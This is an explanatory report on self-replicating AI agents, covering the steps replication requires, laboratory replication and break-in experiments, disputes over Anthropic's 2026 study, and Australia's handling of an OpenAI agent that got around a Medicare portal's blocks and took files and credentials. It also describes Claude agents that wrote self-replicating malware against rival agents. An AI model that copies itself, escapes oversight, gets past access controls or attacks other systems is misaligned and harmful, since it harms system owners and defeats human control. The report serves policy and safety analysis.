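# How Governments Would Respond to a Self-Replicating AI: Threat Classification, Legal Powers and the Gaps in Cyber-Incident Rules

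## What is a self-replicating AI?

A self-replicating AI is an AI agent that can put a working copy of itself on another computer and start it there without human help. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a strict standard for a copy. The agent must reproduce its model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), its application code and the software environment in which both run, and the copy must work.

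Researchers have built agents that copy themselves inside test networks, but nobody is publicly known to have found one spreading in the wild. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, knew of no such case in May 2026, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. In October the AI company Anthropic stressed that it had not yet seen a full rogue replicator either, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. But malicious software has copied itself from machine to machine for decades, and much of what governments could do about a self-replicating AI comes from that experience.

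### Five explanations for one unknown process

Suppose an administrator at a water utility finds an unfamiliar process on a server she manages. It has been issuing commands at night, reading configuration files and opening connections to other machines. She cannot tell from this activity alone what the process is.

It may be authorised automation that a colleague or contractor set up and forgot to mention, either a maintenance script or an AI agent with permission to do the same work. A few phone calls are enough to find out.

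A self-replicating program may be ordinary malware, meaning harmful software whose author fixed its behaviour in advance. An analyst can then compare it with known samples, and taking one copy apart gives her a fair idea of what the other copies will do.

An attacker may be directing an AI agent, having chosen the utility as a target and given the agent a goal. In that case, the agent works out the individual steps, but the police can still look for a person with a motive.

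Or the process may belong to a rogue agent, an AI agent acting outside what its developer or user authorised. A rogue agent need not be malicious or able to replicate. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. A rogue agent's developers are often best placed to stop it, but they may not yet know that anything has gone wrong.

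Finally, the process may be a copy of a self-replicating AI. Ending it removes only that copy, so the administrator still has to find out where it came from and where others are running.

Some of these explanations overlap. An attacker can release a self-replicating AI on purpose, and a rogue agent may or may not be able to copy itself. An agent at a command line can leave much the same traces as a human intruder because both type commands and read the results.

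### How an agent works

On its own, a model turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, and it uses computing power each time. The output depends on the model's weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone with the file of trained weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

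Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory and access to tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website is slow. The scaffolding passes the model the request and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a command, such as one that displays how busy the server is. The scaffolding runs the command and feeds the result back to the model, which produces another command. This loop continues until the task is finished or the agent reaches some limit.

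An agent differs from a script in that nobody writes its sequence of commands beforehand. A script usually stops or repeats the error when it meets one its author did not foresee, but when an agent's command fails, the error message goes back into the model, which may then issue a different command. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, defines agents for policymakers as AI tools "empowered to take action on their own", which might therefore augment or even replace human actors.

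### Why the location of the weights matters

The scaffolding and the model can run on different computers. The scaffolding may be on the utility's server while the model runs in a data centre on another continent, so every turn of the loop crosses the internet.

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and customers send it requests through an interface. The provider can close an account, and it keeps the weights, so an agent built on the model has no access to them. When Palisade Research, a security laboratory, tested replication, agents based on the hosted models Claude and GPT therefore had to install a different, downloadable model on the target computer as a substitute, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. If the provider stops answering an agent's requests, the scaffolding on the utility's server can no longer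 get instructions from a model.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot switch off the copies. An agent that carries these weights and runs them on the computer it occupies does not need a model provider. Researchers led from the University of Toronto built such a worm in an isolated network. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reports that they concluded a commercial platform's refusals, content filters and usage limits offer no protection against it. Responders have to stop such an agent on the computers it runs on or disconnect those computers from the network.

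Some cases fall between these two. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a possible replicator that hosts no model and uses stolen credentials to query models run by commercial AI providers. A provider could cut it off, but would first have to identify which customer accounts it was using. If thieves stole the weights of a hosted model, the developer would have no more power over the stolen copies than over an open-weight release. In the Toronto experiment, devices too weak to run the model forwarded their queries to infected machines with stronger chips, so the model was remote from those devices even though no company was hosting it. For a responder, who controls the machine that holds the weights therefore matters more than whether the agent runs on the same machine.

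### What replication requires

To replicate, an agent needs access to a new machine, a copy of the weights or a route to a model, enough computing power, and a way to keep running. This list is close to the one in RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body for advanced AI. RepliBench (Black, Stickland and colleagues) divides the ability into obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights (moving them out of where their owner keeps them), replicating onto computers, and persisting there for long periods.

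An agent may gain access to a machine lawfully, by being granted it or by renting the machine, or unlawfully, by breaking in. Renting featured prominently in early work. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) set out tests for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which included making money through freelance work or cybercrime and spending it on computing power. Much of the work of 2026 concerns break-ins. The difference matters to investigators because a rented server comes with a customer account and a payment, whereas the owner of a hijacked one probably doesn't know what is running on it.

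The weights are so large that copying them could expose an intruder. Commenting on Palisade's experiments, O'Reilly pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be conspicuous. Smaller models make smaller files, though TechRadar still describes payloads of several gigabytes. An agent might also download the weights from a public site rather than copy them from the machine it came from, a possibility Zhou and Freeman (2026) mention in their study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The new machine would still receive a large transfer, but from a site that many people use for legitimate reasons.

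Computing power also limits an agent. More capable models tend to be larger and to need expensive chips, so an agent capable enough to spread may not fit on the machines that are easiest to enter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that in Anthropic's tests of October 2026, the model that could reliably complete the sequence was far too big for cheap household devices, and the models that fitted on such devices could not yet complete it reliably. Splitting a model into pieces, or shards, across several devices eases the constraint, but the combined model runs very slowly.

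The last requirement matters because computers restart, owners reinstall software, and data centres reclaim capacity that seems unused. A copy that disappears at the first of these events has achieved little. For this reason, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test in which an automated process periodically scales down running services while the agent works.

An agent that lacks any one of the four cannot replicate, so defenders can choose which one to attack. This also means that good scores on the separate parts are only limited evidence that an agent can replicate. Zhou and Freeman found that small models could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

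### Worms, botnets and replicating agents

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. A botnet is a network of computers used together without their owners' consent. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), botnets usually consist of poorly secured devices, such as television boxes, smart appliances and security cameras, and are usually used to send spam, plant malware and flood a target with bogus traffic. Criminals can use a worm to build a botnet, because "worm" describes only how software spreads, not what the infected machines are used for afterwards.

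| | Worm | Botnet | Self-replicating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the next step | The author, in advance, in the program's code | The operators, who send orders to the hijacked machines | The model, on each machine, from the results of its previous steps |
| Whether it adapts | Only in ways that the author built in | When the operators rewrite or extend the software | Yes, as far as the model's ability reaches; the weights themselves stay the same without retraining |
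| Where defenders can stop it | On each infected machine, and by repairing the flaw it uses to spread | At the operators' control servers, if it depends on them, and on each device | At the provider if the model is hosted; otherwise on the machines that hold the weights or run the agent |

Not all longtime worm researchers accept that the right-hand column describes something new. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of the Mirai botnet, explained his doubts in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026). Mirai, whose 2016 attack knocked Amazon, Twitter and other large sites offline for many users, already ran on many kinds of hardware, from routers to internet-connected cameras. But people had to adapt it to each new chip architecture, at the least by recompiling the malware. Bailey thinks the new element is the prospect of AI doing this work,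 which would change "the economics between attackers and defenders" without producing new kinds of attack. He does not think Anthropic's experiments convincingly demonstrated even that.

Bailey also considers the term "self-replicating" somewhat misleading. A classic worm puts an exact copy of its code on the next machine. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely resemble a dropper, a type of malware that gains a foothold and then installs other code. Most machines would receive a small coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, and only some would help run the model. Under the strict definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a machine with only this tool does not hold a replica.

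The objection holds for cheap devices, but less well when an agent reaches a computer strong enough to hold the whole model, as in Palisade's tests. The difference also affects how defenders could respond. Where a few strong machines do the inference for many weak ones, defenders could do disproportionate damage to the network by taking down the strong ones, much as they could with a botnet's control servers. They would have to clear a network of complete copies machine by machine.

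### Loss of control

Policy documents often mention replication together with loss of control, which is a separate idea. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as a situation in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

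Other definitions are stricter. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly describes an operator who can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. An agent might, for example, disrupt a hospital's network for an afternoon before staff manage to shut it down. RAND's wording could cover this case if the harm was grave enough, but the other two would probably exclude it because the staff were able to regain control. The broader wording has an advantage for emergency planning, because officials need to act while control can still be regained.

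Replication can happen without loss of control. An engineer may instruct an agent to start more copies of itself when demand rises and shut them down when it falls, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested agents on a similar task. Researchers who order an agent to copy itself inside a sealed network have not lost control of it either. Palisade's paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people deploy deliberately from agents that replicate on their own initiative. The victims of a deliberately released worm have no control over it, but the person who released it may still be able to stop it.

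Loss of control can also happen without replication. A single agent with wide permissions in a power grid's control system could do great harm before anyone constrained it. Bengio and colleagues write that the danger depends on how critical the systems around an agent are, which channels it can use to affect the world, and what actions it has permission to take. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Some of these signs can take the form of copying, but none of the seven requires it.

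When an AI both replicates itself and escapes human control, the simplest remedy, switching off the machine, no longer ends the incident. Somani and colleagues consider safeguards such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Control can also be lost by accident. A person who deliberately releases an AI worm may later find that it no longer responds to orders, and arresting that person would not stop the copies.

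## Can AI systems copy themselves today?

AI agents told to copy themselves have done so in laboratory tests since late 2024, and by May 2026 some could break into another computer first. But each of the main tests removed an obstacle that a self-replicating AI would face outside the lab, such as a locked device or a shortage of computing power.

One of the earliest claims that AI systems can copy themselves came from Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat! Čínští vědci ověřili dva modely*, the researchers gave agents access to a command line and told them to replicate. Each agent had to identify its own files, copy them and start a second instance on the same computer or a connected one. Agents built on an open-weight model from Meta succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, and those built on Alibaba's Qwen in 90 per cent. Sometimes an agent shut itself down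 by restarting the computer to fix a suspected fault. The agents did not have to break into anything, so these rates show only that a model could copy and restart itself where it already had access.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the parts of self-replication separately. The best models of the time could start instances with a cloud provider and move model weights out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep a deployment running. The Institute later reported that success on tasks of this kind had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It cautioned that models that succeed in simplified tests may not succeed under real-world conditions. A 60 per cent success rate on separate tasks also does not mean a 60 per cent chance of replicating. An agent that had to pass four independent stages,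 and passed each one 60 per cent of the time, would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts.

### Agents that break in first

Palisade Research tested several parts of self-replication together in May 2026. Its agents had to hack a remote computer, install a model there and start it. Edge Briefing AI's *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent, while GPT-5.4 and a smaller Qwen model each reached 33 per cent.

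However, the most successful agents ran on hosted models, so they had to install a substitute model instead of copying themselves. Their 81 per cent success rate measures how well they could break in and set up a model. The Qwen agents copied the model that was running them, so their lower figure is the better measure of replication.

In one run, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction. Edge Briefing AI reports that this took under three hours. The Slop News reports that the researchers stopped the run after three stages, while the last copy was still working, and describes the set-up as deliberately permissive.

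Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, concluded that the world was "rapidly approaching" the point at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI. O'Reilly, the security specialist who had pointed out how conspicuous the file transfers would be, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected a much less alarming result in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. His objection applies to the break-in and the chance of going unnoticed, but does not affect the finding that an agent can install and start a copy once inside.

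The blog Live in the Future extrapolates the rise from 6 to 81 per cent and projects a success rate of 95 per cent by early 2027 at the latest, but it also says that three data points are too few for a reliable forecast. Even a perfect score against weak targets would not show how the same agents would perform against well-defended ones.

The Toronto worm, built with researchers from the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow, addressed a different problem, that of paying for computing power. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 467* that the prototype ran its model on the graphics processors (GPUs) of machines it had compromised, and that the model then worked out how to infect more machines. The worm therefore gained computing power as it spread.

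Both experiments depended on finding machines with powerful chips. These machines are expensive, so their owners have good reason to watch for unauthorized use. Anthropic's researchers asked whether an AI could replicate itself without such machines.

### Anthropic's study of October 2026

Zhou and Freeman published their study on 12 October 2026. They divided replication into five steps, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The model finds a target on the network, gains the right to run code on it, transfers the weights and supporting software, gets inference running on the new device, and tries to repeat the process from there. The researchers tested parts of this sequence in separate experiments, with different models.

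In the first experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of the nine types tested, which Tom's Hardware says ranged from small Nvidia boards and Apple computers to specialised data-centre chips. The result supports the claim that an AI could adapt to devices its author had never seen, but the experiment tested only the fourth of the five steps.

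The researchers also let each generation of the model leave notes for the next. According to Centrum.cz, the success rate for setting up inference then rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. The model's weights did not change between generations, so the improvement came from the notes.

For the second experiment, the team bought fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a single model, Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma4-26B-A4B, across all of them. Each box had 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the whole model. The researchers therefore gave each box two of the model's layers, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) explains. Each layer is one stage of the calculation and needs the previous layer's result, so the work had to pass from box to box.

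The fifteen boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of text, often a little shorter than a word) per second, or about a thousand words an hour. An agent that reads error messages and issues new commands has to produce a lot of text. Centrum.cz reports that setting up inference, the process of running the model, alone took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one.

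This experiment shows that $825 worth of poor hardware can run a fairly capable model. It does not show that a model could assemble such a group of boxes itself, because the researchers bought and connected them. In people's homes, the boxes would be on different internet connections, and owners would switch some of them off. The model would lose two layers each time a box went offline, unless another box held a copy of them.

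#### The replication test

The third experiment prompted the headlines about self-replication. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and placed an agent in the network. The agent had to move from device to device, transfer files and start a model on each one. An agent running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

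No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2. According to Tom's Hardware, the smaller models could have asked a larger one for help but failed to do so usefully. In their summary, Zhou and Freeman credit "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" with completing the simplified test, though some press reports took the open-weight result to mean that only one model in the world could replicate.

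Three design choices limit what the result shows. The first is that every device had a debugging port, a connection meant for software developers, through which the agent could get in without authentication. Anthropic therefore calls the result an "upper bound on real-world success".

The true rate is below that bound, and how far below depends on the target. Standard Android protects the port in several ways, and a well-run company network would add more protections. But Centrum.cz reports that some of the cheapest TV boxes leave the factory with the port open. Criminals exploited boxes of this kind to build Kimwolf, a botnet that La Nouvelle Tribune says infected more than two million devices. Because the test used an open port, it is a poor guide to attacks on a bank or a power company, but a more realistic one for attacks on the least secure consumer devices.

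More importantly, GLM-5.2 did not replicate under the strict definition of a replica. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not fit on the emulated devices. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target. If someone had switched off that server, the copies of Llama would have remained, but the model capable of spreading them would have been gone.

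Finally, the targets were emulators in a closed network. All eight ran the same version of Android, and no owner disconnected one during the experiment. This made the experiment safe and repeatable, but it also removed much of the variety and unreliability found in real devices, which the first two experiments had suggested would slow an agent down.

The model on the TV boxes did not spread. In a separate experiment, a different model, running on other hardware, directed the spreading across a test network. The Indian Express conflated the two experiments, describing the TV boxes and then reporting that "the models were able to replicate" across the network.

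| Test | How the agent got in | What it installed | Where the installed model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | It already had access | Its own model | The same computer or a connected one |
| Palisade, Qwen agents | By exploiting security flaws | Its own model | Servers in several countries |
| Palisade, Claude and GPT agents | By exploiting security flaws | A different, downloadable model | Servers |
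| Toronto worm | By attacking machines in an isolated network | Its own model | Infected machines with strong chips |
| Anthropic, GLM-5.2 | Through an open port | A much smaller model | Emulated Android devices |

### The dispute over the study

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, 2026). He said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis.

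He is right about the present danger, and Anthropic's own caveats support him. But in September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year or sooner AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. The Korea Times says the October post appears to be the first attempt to explain how that could happen, and notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

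Anthropic also has interests at stake. It filed to go public soon after publishing the study, and it sells access to hosted models, which compete with the open-weight models it tested. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan commentary, argues that the paper builds a case for restricting open-weight releases. The commentary also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on them. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for laboratories and governments, told Engadget that a more likely motive was AI companies' worry that their competitors will be reckless. The company's motives do not change the measurements, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat them.

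Bailey objected to the word "self-replicating" and pointed out that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device. He also compared Anthropic's agents with polymorphic worms, which change both their recognisable signature and their behaviour. He argued that an AI botnet could do the same only if it retrained its own models, which Anthropic did not attempt.

The notes that the models passed on weaken this argument a little, because they changed what later generations did without any retraining. But the weights file did not change, which could help defenders who know what to look for. A test with an open port cannot refute Bailey's wider point that misbehaving agents will struggle against hardened devices.

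Other specialists took the study more seriously. According to Geo News, Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried about the prospect of a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices. He thought a worm that didn't depend on a central service might be difficult to contain.

Neither Zhou nor Freeman is known to have answered Martin or Bailey directly. On the day of publication, Freeman wrote on X that he too found the subject "kind of sci-fi", but ended by predicting that replicators were coming "whatever we do". Their study is more restrained. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes its statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

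### When a small model might manage it

Zhou and Freeman's forecast compares a floor, the smallest model that can complete the replication sequence, with a ceiling, the largest model that cheap devices can run. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes them as saying that the floor is still above the ceiling. On their figures, the floor was GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, while they were looking at models with 30 billion or fewer. A 30-billion-parameter model would have to do the same work with about one twenty-fifth of the parameters.

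Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". The Indian Express kept the condition but overstated the projected level, reporting that models could become capable of "autonomously self-replicating across the internet" by that date.

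This difference matters because GLM-5.2 had hacking abilities that it hardly needed in the test, where the port was open. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest in Palisade's hacking tests. A small model could match GLM-5.2's result in Anthropic's network and still be a much weaker hacker, able to spread only to badly protected devices.

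CAISI's comparison also gives some idea of how quickly abilities spread. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and an open-weight model roughly matched its cyber capabilities within about four months. The open-weight model was very large, however, and the projection depends on how much ability developers can fit into a small one. Canal would have expected serious worry to begin around the summer of 2027, though he acknowledged that Anthropic might know more than he did. Bailey also expects self-replicating models to appear, but calls their form and consequences "a completely open question".

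A model small enough to run on a single cheap device is still very limited. Saxton, a blogger, put a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave it some rules and named three devices it could operate. The model obeyed the rules but also tried to operate a fourth, a garage light that did not exist. One evening's trial proves little, but it shows why Anthropic needed fifteen boxes to run something more capable.

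Even a very large botnet would give the model little computing power. Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of the model, according to Centrum.cz. The devices' combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, or five ordinary eight-chip AI servers, so each copy would run extremely slowly. But a botnet can cause harm without much intelligence. Mirai had none, yet it disrupted large parts of the internet by sending traffic from many devices at once.

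Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers' description of three forms a replicator might take: a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a powerful model that quickly breaches data centres, and a model that cheats people out of computing credits. The researchers considered a mixed swarm of models on different hardware a more realistic worst case than any single type. They also expect some agents to eventually run outside human control, but describe this as a prediction that goes beyond their experiments.

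### What the tests leave unknown

The experiments show agents breaking into vulnerable computers, models running on very poor hardware, and small models adapting to unfamiliar devices. None shows a small model doing all three on real household devices.

Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered the scenario worth examining after the rogue-agent incidents of the preceding three months. Geo News quotes her as saying that its likelihood is unknown and is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

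That likelihood depends partly on whether an AI would copy itself without being told to. Fudan's agents and Palisade's Qwen agent replicated because researchers instructed them to. In an Anthropic test of August 2026, researchers asked three groups of Claude agents to convert the same software into three different programming languages, without telling any group about the others. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) reports that the agents detected the conflicting work and within four hours had written self-replicating malware to use against their rivals. Only the malware copied itself, so this was not a self-replicating AI, but the agents had turned to replication to finish an ordinary programming job without being asked to do so.

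It is also unclear how soon anyone would notice a real case. Defenders can usually detect a fast worm from the traffic it generates, and Kimwolf grew so large that it briefly overtook Google in a ranking of the most visited websites. A replicator that took days to copy itself, on TV boxes whose owners had no reason to inspect them, would be much harder to spot early on.

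## How did governments respond when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without their developers' authorisation, and several governments had to respond. Agents built by OpenAI entered an Australian government health portal in June and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. No public account describes any of these agents copying itself to another machine, so officials faced an easier problem than a self-replicating AI would pose. Even so, almost three months passed before anyone told the Australian government about the June intrusion.

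### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case is the best documented. On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, which the Australian Computer Society publishes, compiled a timeline from them.

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme. Its statistics portal gives researchers aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that hold individual claims. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had given an experimental internal model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.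 Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal. (Many accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions and read public and non-public files. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). A Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

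Another 97 days went by before the public heard about it.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Time taken | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email to its discovery | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI |
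| From its discovery to the notice to the Australian Signals Directorate | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| From that notice to the Prime Minister's office and the cyber coordinator | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The two agencies, then Gallagher's office |
| From there to the public statement | 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Senior ministers and security officials |

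#### Eighty-three days before the email

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI's security team to review what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the team discovered the Medicare intrusion during that review. It had documented the incident by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August.

The Australian government's monitoring had not caught the agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia learned of the intrusion because OpenAI had kept records of what its agent did and eventually reviewed them. If an agent were running an open-weight model on hijacked computers, no developer would have such records.

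OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a review of that size could produce false alarms. But OpenAI could have given a provisional warning while it kept checking, so that the agency could search its own logs for signs of the intrusion.

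OpenAI may also have had an earlier chance to raise the matter in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled partly by machine from other press reports. The article does not indicate whether Altman knew about the intrusion at the time.

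#### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, at an address where the public can report security flaws. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

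Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day. The inbox was not staffed around the clock, unlike the agency's security operations centre, and the cybersecurity team found the email at 2.12pm on Friday during a daily check. On Monday the team began to test whether the vulnerability was real, and analysts from the operations centre joined them that night.

On Tuesday 15 September, the team confirmed the vulnerability with the help of penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. At 5.26pm the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. The portal went offline at 6pm, five days and fifteen hours after OpenAI sent the email.

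Services Australia had handled OpenAI's message much as it might have handled a tip from an independent researcher, by first checking whether the flaw existed. That is sensible when the sender is unknown and may be wrong, but OpenAI had built the intruder and was offering evidence. Yet Information Age's timeline shows no contact with OpenAI until 16 September, when ASD approached the company's Australian team.

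The delay did little harm because the intrusion was almost three months old and OpenAI had found no sign of continuing access. A live incident would have left far less time to respond. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, said the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics.

#### A "low" impact incident

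Services Australia rated the incident's impact as "low". Garrett McDonald, its chief information security officer, planned to brief Gallagher's office at a regular catch-up meeting and did so on 17 September. The minister then asked for an urgent formal meeting, which took place the next day.

On Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email, Gallagher's team told the offices of Albanese, Marles and several other ministers about the incident. The National Office of Cyber Security and Michelle McGuinness, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, also learned of it that day.

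Nobody had consulted Australia's AI Safety Institute, which launched early in 2026. At 4.24pm on the Saturday, someone in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. He replied that it had not, because it had focused first on verification, mitigation and searching for further activity. The minister's representative suggested advising the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

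The low grade was defensible given the data involved. The portal held aggregate statistics, and nobody has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. But the grade did not reflect the fact that the intruder was an AI agent OpenAI was testing. The company was already examining its other runs for similar behaviour, so there was reason to warn other agencies quickly, even if the damage to this one was slight.

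By 18 September, officials were also worried about publicity. That day, an employee in Gallagher's office noted that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents overseas and had promised to publish any more within six or 12 business days, depending on how much investigation they needed. McDonald said he would seek an agreement that neither side would need to break, under which OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. The portal had been offline for three days, so publication would no longer have exposed it to copycats, but it might have complicated the continuing review of its logs. Officials were seeking this control over publication shortly before Albanese criticised OpenAI for being slow to inform the government.

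#### Whether the agent took credentials

Accounts conflict on whether the agent obtained credentials (passwords or keys that give access to a system). OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that it had. A briefing for Gallagher on 18 September gave the same assurance in very similar words, although Services Australia was still checking its logs against OpenAI's account.

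OpenAI changed its position in a post published in the United States on 28 September, which The Business Times quotes, saying that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". This later statement deserves more weight because it followed further investigation and OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the incident. Neither The Business Times nor A News specifies what the credentials gave access to, and OpenAI still said it had found no evidence of access to individual patient records.

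The correction came after ministers had received the original assurance and Albanese had spoken publicly. For at least eight days, the government's internal account was wrong on this point and matched that of the company responsible for the intruder.

A smaller conflict concerns three other Australian organisations that OpenAI identified as involved in the activity: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health, and the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research. Information Age reported in September that Marles considered these interactions "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. According to the later timeline, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles may have been right that it obtained only public information there, but it is hard to call the attempt normal.

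### From a public statement to planned laws

Albanese was in New York for the UN General Assembly when he announced the intrusion on 24 September Australian time. He had already complained to Altman about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with ASD's help and commissioned a rapid review of its procedures. Gallagher asked for the portal's data to move to the government's newer and better protected open-data site.

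OpenAI apologised a few days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident" and conceded that it should have responded better. It promised technical support to the affected agencies, tighter network restrictions on its models and an Australian task force with independent experts. It also said it would use a global fund of US$1 billion to help pay for stronger cyber defences.

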